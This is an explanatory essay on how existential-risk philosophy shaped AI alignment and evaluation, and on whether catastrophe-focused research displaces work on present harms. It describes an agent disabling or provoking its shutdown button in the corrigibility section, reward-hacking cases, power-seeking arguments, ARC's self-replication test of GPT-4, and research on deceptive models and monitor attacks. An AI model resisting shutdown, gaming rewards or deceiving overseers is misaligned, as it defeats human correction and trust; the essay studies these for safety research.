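# From existential-risk philosophy to AI alignment and evaluation, and whether the focus on catastrophe crowds out present harms

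## The dispute and its basic terms

AI alignment is research on making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Dangerous-capability evaluation means testing AI models for abilities that would enable severe harm, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack. Much work in both fields descends from philosophical writing about human extinction. Critics say this origin has left researchers, funders and governments fixated on unlikely catastrophes, while AI systems already harm people through discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes and surveillance.

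The dispute predates today's chatbots, but it drew wide notice in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that other researchers who also work on AI risks replied that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick made a similar complaint in an interview for the Axios article *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). He granted that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but feared that talk of it leaves no room for anything else, including what AI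 will do to jobs. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the extinction scenario a story that the AI industry has imposed.

The dispute tends to merge a historical question, where alignment and evaluation research came from, with a causal one, whether the emphasis on catastrophe takes attention or money away from work on present harms. Answering one does not settle the other. A field could descend entirely from extinction philosophy and displace nothing, if its money came from donors who would never have funded work on biased hiring software, and a field with no philosophical ancestry could still use up a ministry budget that would otherwise have funded such work. Bristow and colleagues make a related point about the worth of ideas, that a research community may have objectionable origins and evolve in valuable directions, or the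 reverse. The history is still useful because it suggests which assumptions to look for in the field's present choice of problems.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope ranges from a single person, through a region and the whole living population, to all or nearly all future generations. Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk is crushing and affects practically all future generations. Extinction is the most obvious case, and the paper lists three more: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity,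 reaches it in an irremediably flawed form, or reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them.

On this scheme, a world war fought with conventional weapons is an "endurable" global risk because humanity could eventually recover. Calamity Theory's *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical chapter on the 2002 paper, objects that this sets the threshold needlessly high and leaves out mass suffering short of extinction. Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection, writing that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable and that such a risk may well be terminal for a persecuted group. The objection still has some force because the later paper also ranks the categories, holding that an existential risk is more serious than any other kind of risk with the same probability.

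Many people use the term more narrowly than Bostrom did. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford centre where he worked, conceded that "existential risk" is jargon and that "extinction risk" is sometimes better because everyone understands it. Definitions that Congress enacted in 2022, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, limit existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction. Some AI ethics researchers use the term more broadly, for threats to the existence of particular individuals or communities.

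Catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death, whether or not humanity could recover. Legal definitions set very different thresholds. The U.S. Code defines "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. California's law on frontier AI developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The whole human population is about eight orders of magnitude larger than 50 people. Under the California law, the incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its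 developer or user. A hiring system that discriminated against a million applicants would fall outside this definition.

Participants in the debate often ignore these differences. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides, including the critic Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of such risks, switch between "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme". This loose usage matters when interpreting evidence. A law against incidents that kill 50 people shows that legislators take catastrophic risk seriously, but it reveals little about their views on extinction.

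### Present harms, alignment and evaluation

Present harms are harms that AI systems already cause. "Near-term concerns" also include harms that people expect within a few years, such as the job losses that worry Mollick. Bristow and colleagues dislike the terms "near term" and "long term". They point out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI systems may do significant damage within a decade, if they have not already begun to. They add that "near term" can sound like an accusation of short-sightedness.

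Alignment is also more complicated than its one-line definition suggests. What a designer or user intends may differ from what they say, what their behaviour reveals and what is good for them, and different people's wishes conflict. The term also covers harms short of catastrophe. A credit-scoring model that penalises an ethnic group is misaligned in the plain sense, although Bristow and colleagues find the term euphemistic in such a case. The link to extinction depends on an additional thesis called instrumental convergence, according to which agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. If that is right, a capable system with slightly wrong goals might resist correction.

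The term "evaluation" likewise covers harms of any size. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes safety evaluation as assessing how far a system can produce harmful outputs, such as hate speech and instructions for making dangerous chemical compounds. Dangerous-capability evaluation covers the severe end of that range. Its designers work from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a given harm could come about. (In computer security, the phrase has a narrower meaning, a specification of an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.) Whoever picks the threat models decides which harms get tested, so a bias inherited from philosophy would most likely appear in that choice.

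Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Looser definitions include only the weaker claim that a person in the far future counts as much as a person today, which someone could accept while doubting that anyone can steer the far future. Bostrom argues from equal weight to priority using expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the future could hold a vast number of lives, even a small reduction in the chance of losing it has great expected value. A person can also fear extinction without accepting any of these claims, because it would kill everyone now alive.

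### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety and AI ethics are two overlapping research communities. AI safety has historically focused mainly on severe future risks, and AI ethics on fairness, accountability and present harms. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. They trace the alignment community to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, and add that many of its current members joined to reduce existential risk. They warn that the two labels describe stereotypes that many researchers do not fit. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, treat the division as a continuing struggle over scarce resources, including public attention and funding.

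Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against the Catastrophic Conception of AI safety, on which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. They favour the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Research on bias, privacy and misinformation then belongs to the field as much as research on bioterrorism or rogue agents. They say that many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked, but that websites, mission statements and introductory texts in the field often assume the narrow one.

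They judge the rival definitions by whether each explains why the field's standard research programmes belong together and whether it helps to reduce harm. On the first point, they argue that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special tie to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it was trained on, and a definition that puts the two outputs in separate fields hides this common cause. On the second point, they argue that the narrow definition automatically demotes work on present harms, keeps experts on those harms out of policy discussions, and lets developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

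The definition excludes topics that are not primarily about reducing harm, such as the legitimacy of a company's power, justice for people whom an algorithm has wronged, and the use of AI to help people flourish.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field would not have to neglect the worst outcomes. Work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority, but it would still come first if it reduced more expected harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it does not. The explanatory half of their argument is stronger than the practical half, which compares imagined research communities and stipulates that the broad one allocates effort by expected harm reduction. Real funders and laboratories might adopt the broad name without changing how they spend. Their proposal would still directly affect how AI safety funding is measured, because a grant for research on biased models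 counts as part of that funding under the broad definition and as competing with it under the narrow one.

### What crowding out means

The focus on catastrophe crowds out present harms if they receive less attention or fewer resources than they would have without that focus. Nobody observed what they would have received, so a change from last year's level, whether a drop or a rise, cannot by itself show whether crowding out occurred.

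Four different things could suffer: public concern, research effort, money and political action. The claim about public concern has its own name, the distraction hypothesis, which says that hearing about existential risk makes people less concerned about present harms. The four need not move together. A researcher's hours and a legislature's calendar are limited, whereas a reader alarmed by one danger of AI may become more alert to the others. Swoboda and colleagues argue on such grounds that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, though they allow that some trade-offs may exist. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute.)

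The usual mistake about money is to confuse the share a cause receives with the amount. Suppose a funder spends 10 million dollars a year on AI risks, 6 million of it on present harms and 4 million on catastrophe. A new donor then adds 6 million for catastrophe alone. The share for present harms falls from 60% to 37.5%, but the new money has displaced nothing, because present harms would have received the same 6 million without it. Suppose instead that the total stays at 10 million and the funder moves 2 million from present harms to catastrophe. The share falls less, to 40%, but present harms lose 2 million dollars.

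The first verdict depends on where the extra 6 million came from. Suppose it was ordinary growth in the funder's budget, which the funder would otherwise have divided in the old proportion. Present harms would then have received 9.6 million instead of 6 million, so 3.6 million was displaced even though their funding did not fall. Accounts alone cannot show whether this is what happened.

### What each kind of evidence can test

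Bristow and colleagues urge researchers to test the contested claims empirically where they can, such as the claim about competition for resources and attention. The available methods test different parts of that claim. A survey experiment randomly assigns people to read about existential risk or about something else, then compares their concern about present harms. The comparison group shows how concerned people would be if they hadn't read about existential risk, which makes this the most direct test of the distraction hypothesis. However, it measures what people report soon after reading, not budgets or votes.

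Publication studies count what the two communities write about and how far their subjects overlap. They can reveal a division of labour, but not what safety researchers would otherwise have worked on. Figures for news coverage, funding and staffing over time show whether attention to present harms has fallen. If it has risen, the crudest version of the charge is wrong, though it might have risen faster without the competition. Laws show whether governments that act on catastrophic risk also act on deepfakes or discrimination, but not whether other bills went undrafted for lack of time.

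Incidents in which AI systems do serious damage or escape their developers' control are evidence about how speculative the severe risks are. They cannot show whether attention to those risks has reduced attention to present harms, but they do affect how large a reduction, if there is one, would be worth accepting.

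## How existential-risk philosophy became alignment research

Alignment researchers cite earlier philosophers, keep their terms and rebuild their thought experiments, so a reader can trace single ideas from essays about the fate of humanity to papers about simulated robots and video games. Comparing the two also shows how much the researchers discarded. But a large part of what people now call AI safety came from engineering, so these citations don't capture it.

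### From Wiener to *Superintelligence*

In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published an essay about machines that learn. He warned that as machines grow more efficient, the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine" comes nearer, because such machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* links this passage to today's AI safety culture. Alignment researchers still quote another remark from the essay, that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire. Wiener's worry came from the engineering of control systems and does not depend on a theory about future generations.

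Five years later the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines could improve rapidly by designing their successors. As Burden recounts in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument has an unstated premise that each improvement makes the next one at least about as easy. If every gain in design skill takes more work than the last, progress slows down.

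The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in 1993 and named human extinction as one possible result. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". Burden finds Rees's scepticism reasonable, because nobody had yet supported the claims with a formal framework or observations.

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom classed the loss of control that Wiener and Good had feared as an existential risk. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of extinction, along with nuclear war, engineered disease and the misuse of nanotechnology. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the matter of the solar system into a calculating device, killing that person in the process.

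Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI himself. In 2001 he proposed a "Friendly AI" whose main goal would be to become friendlier, refining its idea of friendliness from experience. In 2004 he proposed in Coherent Extrapolated Volition that a powerful AI should carry out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", acting where those improved wishes agree. Burden observes that the proposal does not settle how much agreement is enough, and describes it as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint.

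Yudkowsky now regards most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete. The institute stopped trying to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, turned to the dangers and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Few alignment researchers today work on either proposal, but the question of where a machine should get its goals if nobody can write down what people value, which was behind both, lasted much longer.

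In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-seeking system would develop "drives" to preserve itself, improve itself, behave rationally, acquire resources and keep its goals unchanged. The last drive arises because the system would evaluate a proposed new goal by its current one. For example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips would make fewer of them if that goal changed, so it would evaluate the change as a mistake.

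Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same means because those means are useful for many different goals. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The orthogonality thesis challenges the expectation that a more intelligent machine will have better morals.

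*Superintelligence* (2014) combined these arguments. If Good was right about the intelligence explosion, the first system to surpass the others might advance too fast for anyone to correct its goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, nobody can count on those goals being humane. Instrumental convergence gives the system a reason to gather resources and block interference whatever its goal, and the outcome could be an existential catastrophe as the 2002 paper defined it.

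In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a system that aims to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a factory. Limiting the goal does not obviously help. If the designers ask for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown, the system can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. It therefore keeps counting, and building a planet-sized counting machine would make it slightly more certain. Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases like these, in which a system does what its designers asked in a way they never wanted.

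Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and Burden suggests that the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. Burden also sees a weakness in the book, which is that nearly all of its reasoning assumes an AI system is an agent that maximises expected value. Humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave this way, so general intelligence evidently does not require it, though advanced AI systems might still behave this way.

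### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (2015) turned Omohundro's claim about self-preservation into a design problem. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. They looked for a way to assign values to outcomes so that an agent would shut down when someone pressed a button, would neither prevent nor cause the press, and would build the same behaviour into any systems it created.

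Suppose an agent takes whichever action has the highest expected value. Finishing its task is worth 10, being shut down is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button before it finishes. If it leaves the button working, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Disabling the button subtracts 1 but guarantees that the agent finishes, so the value is 10 − 1 = 9. The agent disables the button because it can't finish the task while switched off, even though it has no fear of death and no wish to survive for its own sake.

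Making shutdown worth more, the obvious remedy, can give the agent a reason to seek it. If the designers set its value at 12, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11. An agent that can get its overseers to press the button for certain, for instance by alarming them, will receive 12, so it seeks shutdown and abandons the task.

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it (cost 1) | Provoke a shutdown (no cost) |
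|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 11 | 9 | 12 |

With these numbers, any value between 8 and 10 produces the behaviour the designers want. That margin exists only because the agent incurs a penalty for disabling the button. If the penalty falls to zero, the lower limit rises to 10, and only a value of exactly 10 keeps the agent from tampering. A more capable agent would presumably find the button easier to disable, which would make the margin narrowest in the cases where it matters most.

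Giving shutdown and task completion equal value also creates a problem. Burden explains that an agent indifferent to shutdown has an incentive to take large risks and then force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Suppose shutdown and the finished task are both worth 10, and the agent can choose between a safe method that always yields 10 and a reckless one that yields 20 one time in ten and otherwise 0. Without the option of shutdown, the reckless method has an expected value of 2. But an agent that can force a shutdown after a bad result gets 10 instead of 0, which raises the expected value to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, more than the safe method yields.

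Soares and his co-authors studied a more careful version, in which the designers adjust the value of shutdown to always match the value the agent expects from continuing. The agent then has no incentive to resist shutdown or to keep the button working. It will take a slightly quicker plan, worth 10.1, even if that plan happens to cut the wire to the button. It also has no reason to give a button to any helper programs it writes. In the paper, they found no assignment of values that met every condition.

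*Corrigibility* is a very direct descendant of existential-risk philosophy. It adopts the convergence thesis and the picture of an agent that maximises expected value, but doesn't need the rest of Bostrom's argument. Its mathematics doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, an account of what humanity ought to value or any claim about the long-term future, and its abstract mentions neither extinction nor existential risk. Its authors nevertheless worked at two of the institutions that did most to publicise existential risk from AI.

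### From paperclips to cleaning robots

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later helped to found the AI company Anthropic. The paper replaces the superintelligence with an office cleaning robot and describes five ways in which it could go wrong:

- The robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer (negative side effects).
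- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera (reward hacking).
- Its owner has no time to check each judgement about what counts as rubbish (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It applies habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Reward hacking is perverse instantiation on a scale that a laboratory can study, and experimenters soon had real cases. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes a simulated agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants in view and put a bucket over its head. Another system was rewarded for how high the top of a red block stood when the system released it. The designers wanted it to stack the red block on a blue one, but it stood the red block on end.

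*Concrete Problems* cites *Superintelligence* as an example of the extreme scenarios that others had concentrated on. It adds that such scenarios tend to make discussion speculative and imprecise, and that one can discuss accidents productively without them. The paper therefore kept the idea that a system may follow its instructions literally and still defeat their purpose, but set aside superintelligence and extinction.

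It also kept the assumption that an accident is a departure from what the designer intended. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe criticised this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which examined failures of systems in use and argued for a wider framing that includes the surrounding society and institutions. The inherited definition excludes present harms that designers intended, such as when a welfare office's system denies people benefits exactly as planned.

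The third translation was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. A programmer usually writes the formula for the reward, but Christiano and colleagues had the system learn it from people. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network estimates each clip's total reward and adjusts its estimates to fit the person's choices. If it gives one clip a total of 2 and the other a total of 1, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. The agent trains to earn more of the estimated reward and produces new clips to compare, and the cycle repeats.

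A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers spent about two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and by OpenAI's account the robot trained on a person's choices performed it more elegantly than the one trained with the formula. But the method was open to a familiar failure. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

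This method offers a way to decide where a machine's goals should come from, as Yudkowsky had asked, but it keeps almost nothing of his answer. Coherent Extrapolated Volition would base those goals on what people would want if they were wiser, to the extent that their wishes agreed, whereas the 2017 method uses the preferences people actually have, without correcting for ignorance or haste or requiring that anyone else share them. The paper cites *Superintelligence* in a sentence about the gap between human values and the objectives of reinforcement learning systems, but it doesn't mention extinction. The technique later became a standard step in training chatbots, where it affects how politely they answer as well as what they refuse.

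The problem stays recognisable across these three papers, but the reason for caring about it changes. The experiments give the same results whatever the experimenter fears, and a company with no interest in the far future still has a commercial reason to want a robot that does what its customers mean. The new reason therefore need not be a disguise for the old one, as a critic might suspect. Burden dates the shift to the years just after *Superintelligence*, when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, gave researchers systems they could experiment on. Before 2014 the work had been largely theoretical.

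### How the ideas spread

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang studied how researchers came to read the work they cite, which citations alone don't show. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund, a foundation that paid for work on AI risk. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had known a close-knit group of people with these interests who were outside the mainstream, and she wanted to see what a sudden supply of money would do.

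The team looked at the fund's grants and then at the activities through which the community shapes its members and produces its knowledge. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, lists four: online community-building through career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The team's main claim is that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas circulating.

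In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that the community's recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy, and that they tended to read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They posted research on web forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work. Organisations within the community also ran opinion surveys whose figures reached journalists and policymakers.

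The forums have their own quality controls. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a post about AI risk discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that moderators review each new user's first contribution by hand and that readers vote posts up or down. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the result as a separate intellectual ecosystem that shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

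Money also brought in outsiders. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX grants to buy a semester free of teaching and treated them like any other grants, without looking into the project behind them. She also said that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention ties to effective altruism. If such omissions were common, counting citations to Bostrom would understate the influence of his ideas on research.

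The study describes a mechanism well but does not measure its effect. The team chose its four sites because the community operates through them, so it was bound to find the community there. It did not study AI ethics or any other research community in the same way, and people who don't worry about extinction also use forums, fellowships and prizes. The study also cannot show how much alignment research would have happened without the recruiting. A machine-learning student who joined a reading group in 2022 might have ended up working on reward hacking anyway, because AI systems kept doing it.

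The paper's publication history also calls for some care. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue of *First Monday* in which it appeared, said the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, defended this as a supportive process for work that had been hard to publish, and recalled that earlier reviewers had called some of the papers negative or too sweeping. Ahmed is an open critic of the field, and told UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that a niche set of ideas had suddenly taken hold of policymakers' imaginations. None of this makes the description false, but sympathetic reviewers are less likely to ask whether "one community" is the right unit. Ahmed kept meeting people who said they liked the community but did not agree with all of its ideas.

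### Other ancestors

Émile Torres, who once worked on AI safety and was also interviewed for the podcast, made the strongest version of the single-origin claim, saying that the field "emerged directly out of" the TESCREAL movement (an acronym for a group of transhumanist and related ideologies). In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) offer the most systematic evidence against this view. They argue that AI safety grew naturally out of the safety engineering that earlier made aircraft, medicines and computer networks more reliable.

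The two researchers searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations outward from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems*. Screening reduced nearly 2,800 candidates to 383 papers, which they read and sorted by the kind of risk addressed.

The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when training data is mislabelled or an image is slightly corrupted. The next group covered a lack of monitoring, including privacy violations and models too opaque to inspect. Another covered adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input or poisons the training data to fool a model. The smallest of the eight groups, undesirable behaviour, contains the work that descends most clearly from the philosophers' ideas: research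 on agents that rewrite their own code or tamper with their own reward signal, research on corrigibility, and some papers that discuss existential risk directly.

These results refute the claim that everything under the name "AI safety" comes from extinction philosophy. They are weaker evidence about alignment in particular. A search for "robust" will find many papers on statistical noise that researchers would have written without Bostrom's work, and the review is partly an argument for counting such papers as AI safety. It also leaves out most preprints and all of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the work focused on extinction appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, so it misses later research.

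The inference from resemblance to descent is even weaker, because two fields may come to resemble each other by facing similar problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that work on robustness "mirrors" reliability engineering, and that safe exploration resembles the mathematics of control systems. Showing descent would require evidence such as citations, researchers who moved between the fields, or borrowed methods. The review has some evidence of this kind. For example, AI researchers took formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, from the checking of software and hardware.

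The review's best historical evidence concerns reinforcement learning. According to the review, early work on safer agents responded mainly to technical and computational difficulties in the method, and researchers explicitly set out to align an agent's rewards with human goals only later. One of the review's 11 starting points is a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. This forerunner of learning from human preferences owed nothing to Bostrom. The paper appeared in the year Yudkowsky founded his institute and 14 years before *Superintelligence*.

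The influence of existential-risk philosophy on alignment research therefore varies by topic. Corrigibility came out of that philosophy through people who worked in its institutions, while research on noisy data and adversarial attacks mostly began elsewhere. Work on preference learning and reward hacking draws on both reinforcement learning, which supplied the methods, and the philosophers, who gave a reason to treat scattered technical nuisances as one problem and to expect it to grow worse as systems became more capable. That expectation rests largely on instrumental convergence.

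### The dispute over instrumental convergence

Thorstad argues that nobody has established the convergence thesis in a form strong enough to support the case for existential risk. Bostrom inferred that many agents will probably pursue power because it would help with a wide range of goals. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Even an agent that pursues power might stop at a modest amount, as most people do. The argument for catastrophe works only if agents pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity, a much stronger claim that Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

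Defenders usually support the strong claim by pointing to misalignment. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but a system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned and harmless. Defenders need to show a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values some other goal enough to outweigh it. He finds no such system among the standard examples. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, hoarded keys and ignored the chests, but it was a very simple program. Language models learn from text on nearly every subject and show considerable moral understanding. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

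Other defenders have tried to prove the thesis mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each one. They defined a state's power, roughly, as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. In one of their examples, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that offers more choices, or switch off permanently. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of distributing them among the states favour the rooms as favour switching off. In that sense, "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

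Thorstad has three objections. First, an agent may avoid shutdown for the sake of any goal, including a wish to help people, so the theorem does not show that agents will set out to disempower humanity. Second, the result depends on how the states are defined. If designers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering the network. If that is right, designers have an easy fix. But if a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, counting states was never a good guide to what an agent would do. Third, an agent acts on the values it has, and shuffled versions of those values are irrelevant unless it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad's example is that he could in principle have valued robbing an old lady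 above helping her across the street, but it was not a matter of luck that he didn't.

This last objection seriously weakens the theorem as a forecast, because training gives a system its values and Turner's model contains no training. The bank example is less convincing. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about other people, and whether an artificial agent would care about them is the matter in dispute. Training might produce that concern, but GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours is poor evidence that it has, because a system with bad goals would also have refused. Thorstad himself grants that such a system would have reason to conceal its goals.

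A defender can also question the standard Thorstad sets. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents", but the argument he attacks, which he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. If companies deploy thousands of capable systems, a failure far too rare to count as a general tendency could still be a disaster. This is probably the defenders' best reply, but it gives up the general thesis about intelligent agents that would have made catastrophe the expected result. The claim that some system might fail badly leaves the probability open, and neither the keys-and-chests example nor Turner's theorem provides an estimate.

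Thorstad concludes that if the case for AI catastrophe is weaker than its supporters think, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. This matters for how much money and political effort the danger deserves. It matters less for whether the research is worth doing, because the shutdown problem arises even if only the modest version of the thesis is true. An agent that disables its off switch to finish a routine task is defective even if it threatens no one's survival, and engineers can test whether a given system does this.

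## How alignment concerns became model evaluation

Researchers could not test claims about power-seeking machines until machines could attempt to seek power. Large language models made such tests possible, because a short program can turn a model's written output into computer commands. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, used such a program to test whether the model could copy itself and cover its own costs without human help. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, was the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

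### The test of GPT-4

OpenAI described the test in the system card at the end of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A system card covers a model's risks and the developer's measures against them. OpenAI explained its interest in such a test by appealing to instrumental convergence, and cited Omohundro, Bostrom and Turner. The card is therefore direct evidence that existential-risk philosophy shaped what OpenAI chose to test.

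The test did not depend on the argument, because ARC measured whether GPT-4 *could* gather resources and copy itself, and that ability would also matter if a human criminal gave the orders. ARC's researchers connected the model to a loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tested whether the resulting program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included conducting a phishing attack on a particular person and installing an open-source language model on a new server.

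ARC found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating autonomously, but it could not fine-tune them (train them further on the tasks). The version OpenAI released was better at handling long text and solving problems, two weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final model before anyone could judge it reliably, but released it without waiting for those experiments.

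### From one test to a set of institutions

According to METR's *Updates*, ARC announced in September 2023 that its evaluation team would separate, and the team became an independent non-profit called METR that December. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that it also hired from funding and recruiting organisations tied to effective altruism. METR states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access to models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but companies can still deny METR access in future.

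METR has since moved beyond testing finished models. In January 2025, it argued that a model can be dangerous before the public uses it, so testing just before release is too late. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

Apollo Research started in London in May 2023 with a narrower concern from alignment theory, that models might be deceptive. Its founding announcement defined deception as a model appearing aligned when it is not, and called this one of the most important steps in many catastrophic scenarios (Apollo Research, 2023). A month later, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a start-up grant of $1,535,480, which it classed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023). In a review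 of its first year, Apollo Research reported that the UK's AI Safety Institute had contracted it to develop deception evaluations, and that it had advised an AI company on the part of its safety policy that dealt with deceptive alignment.

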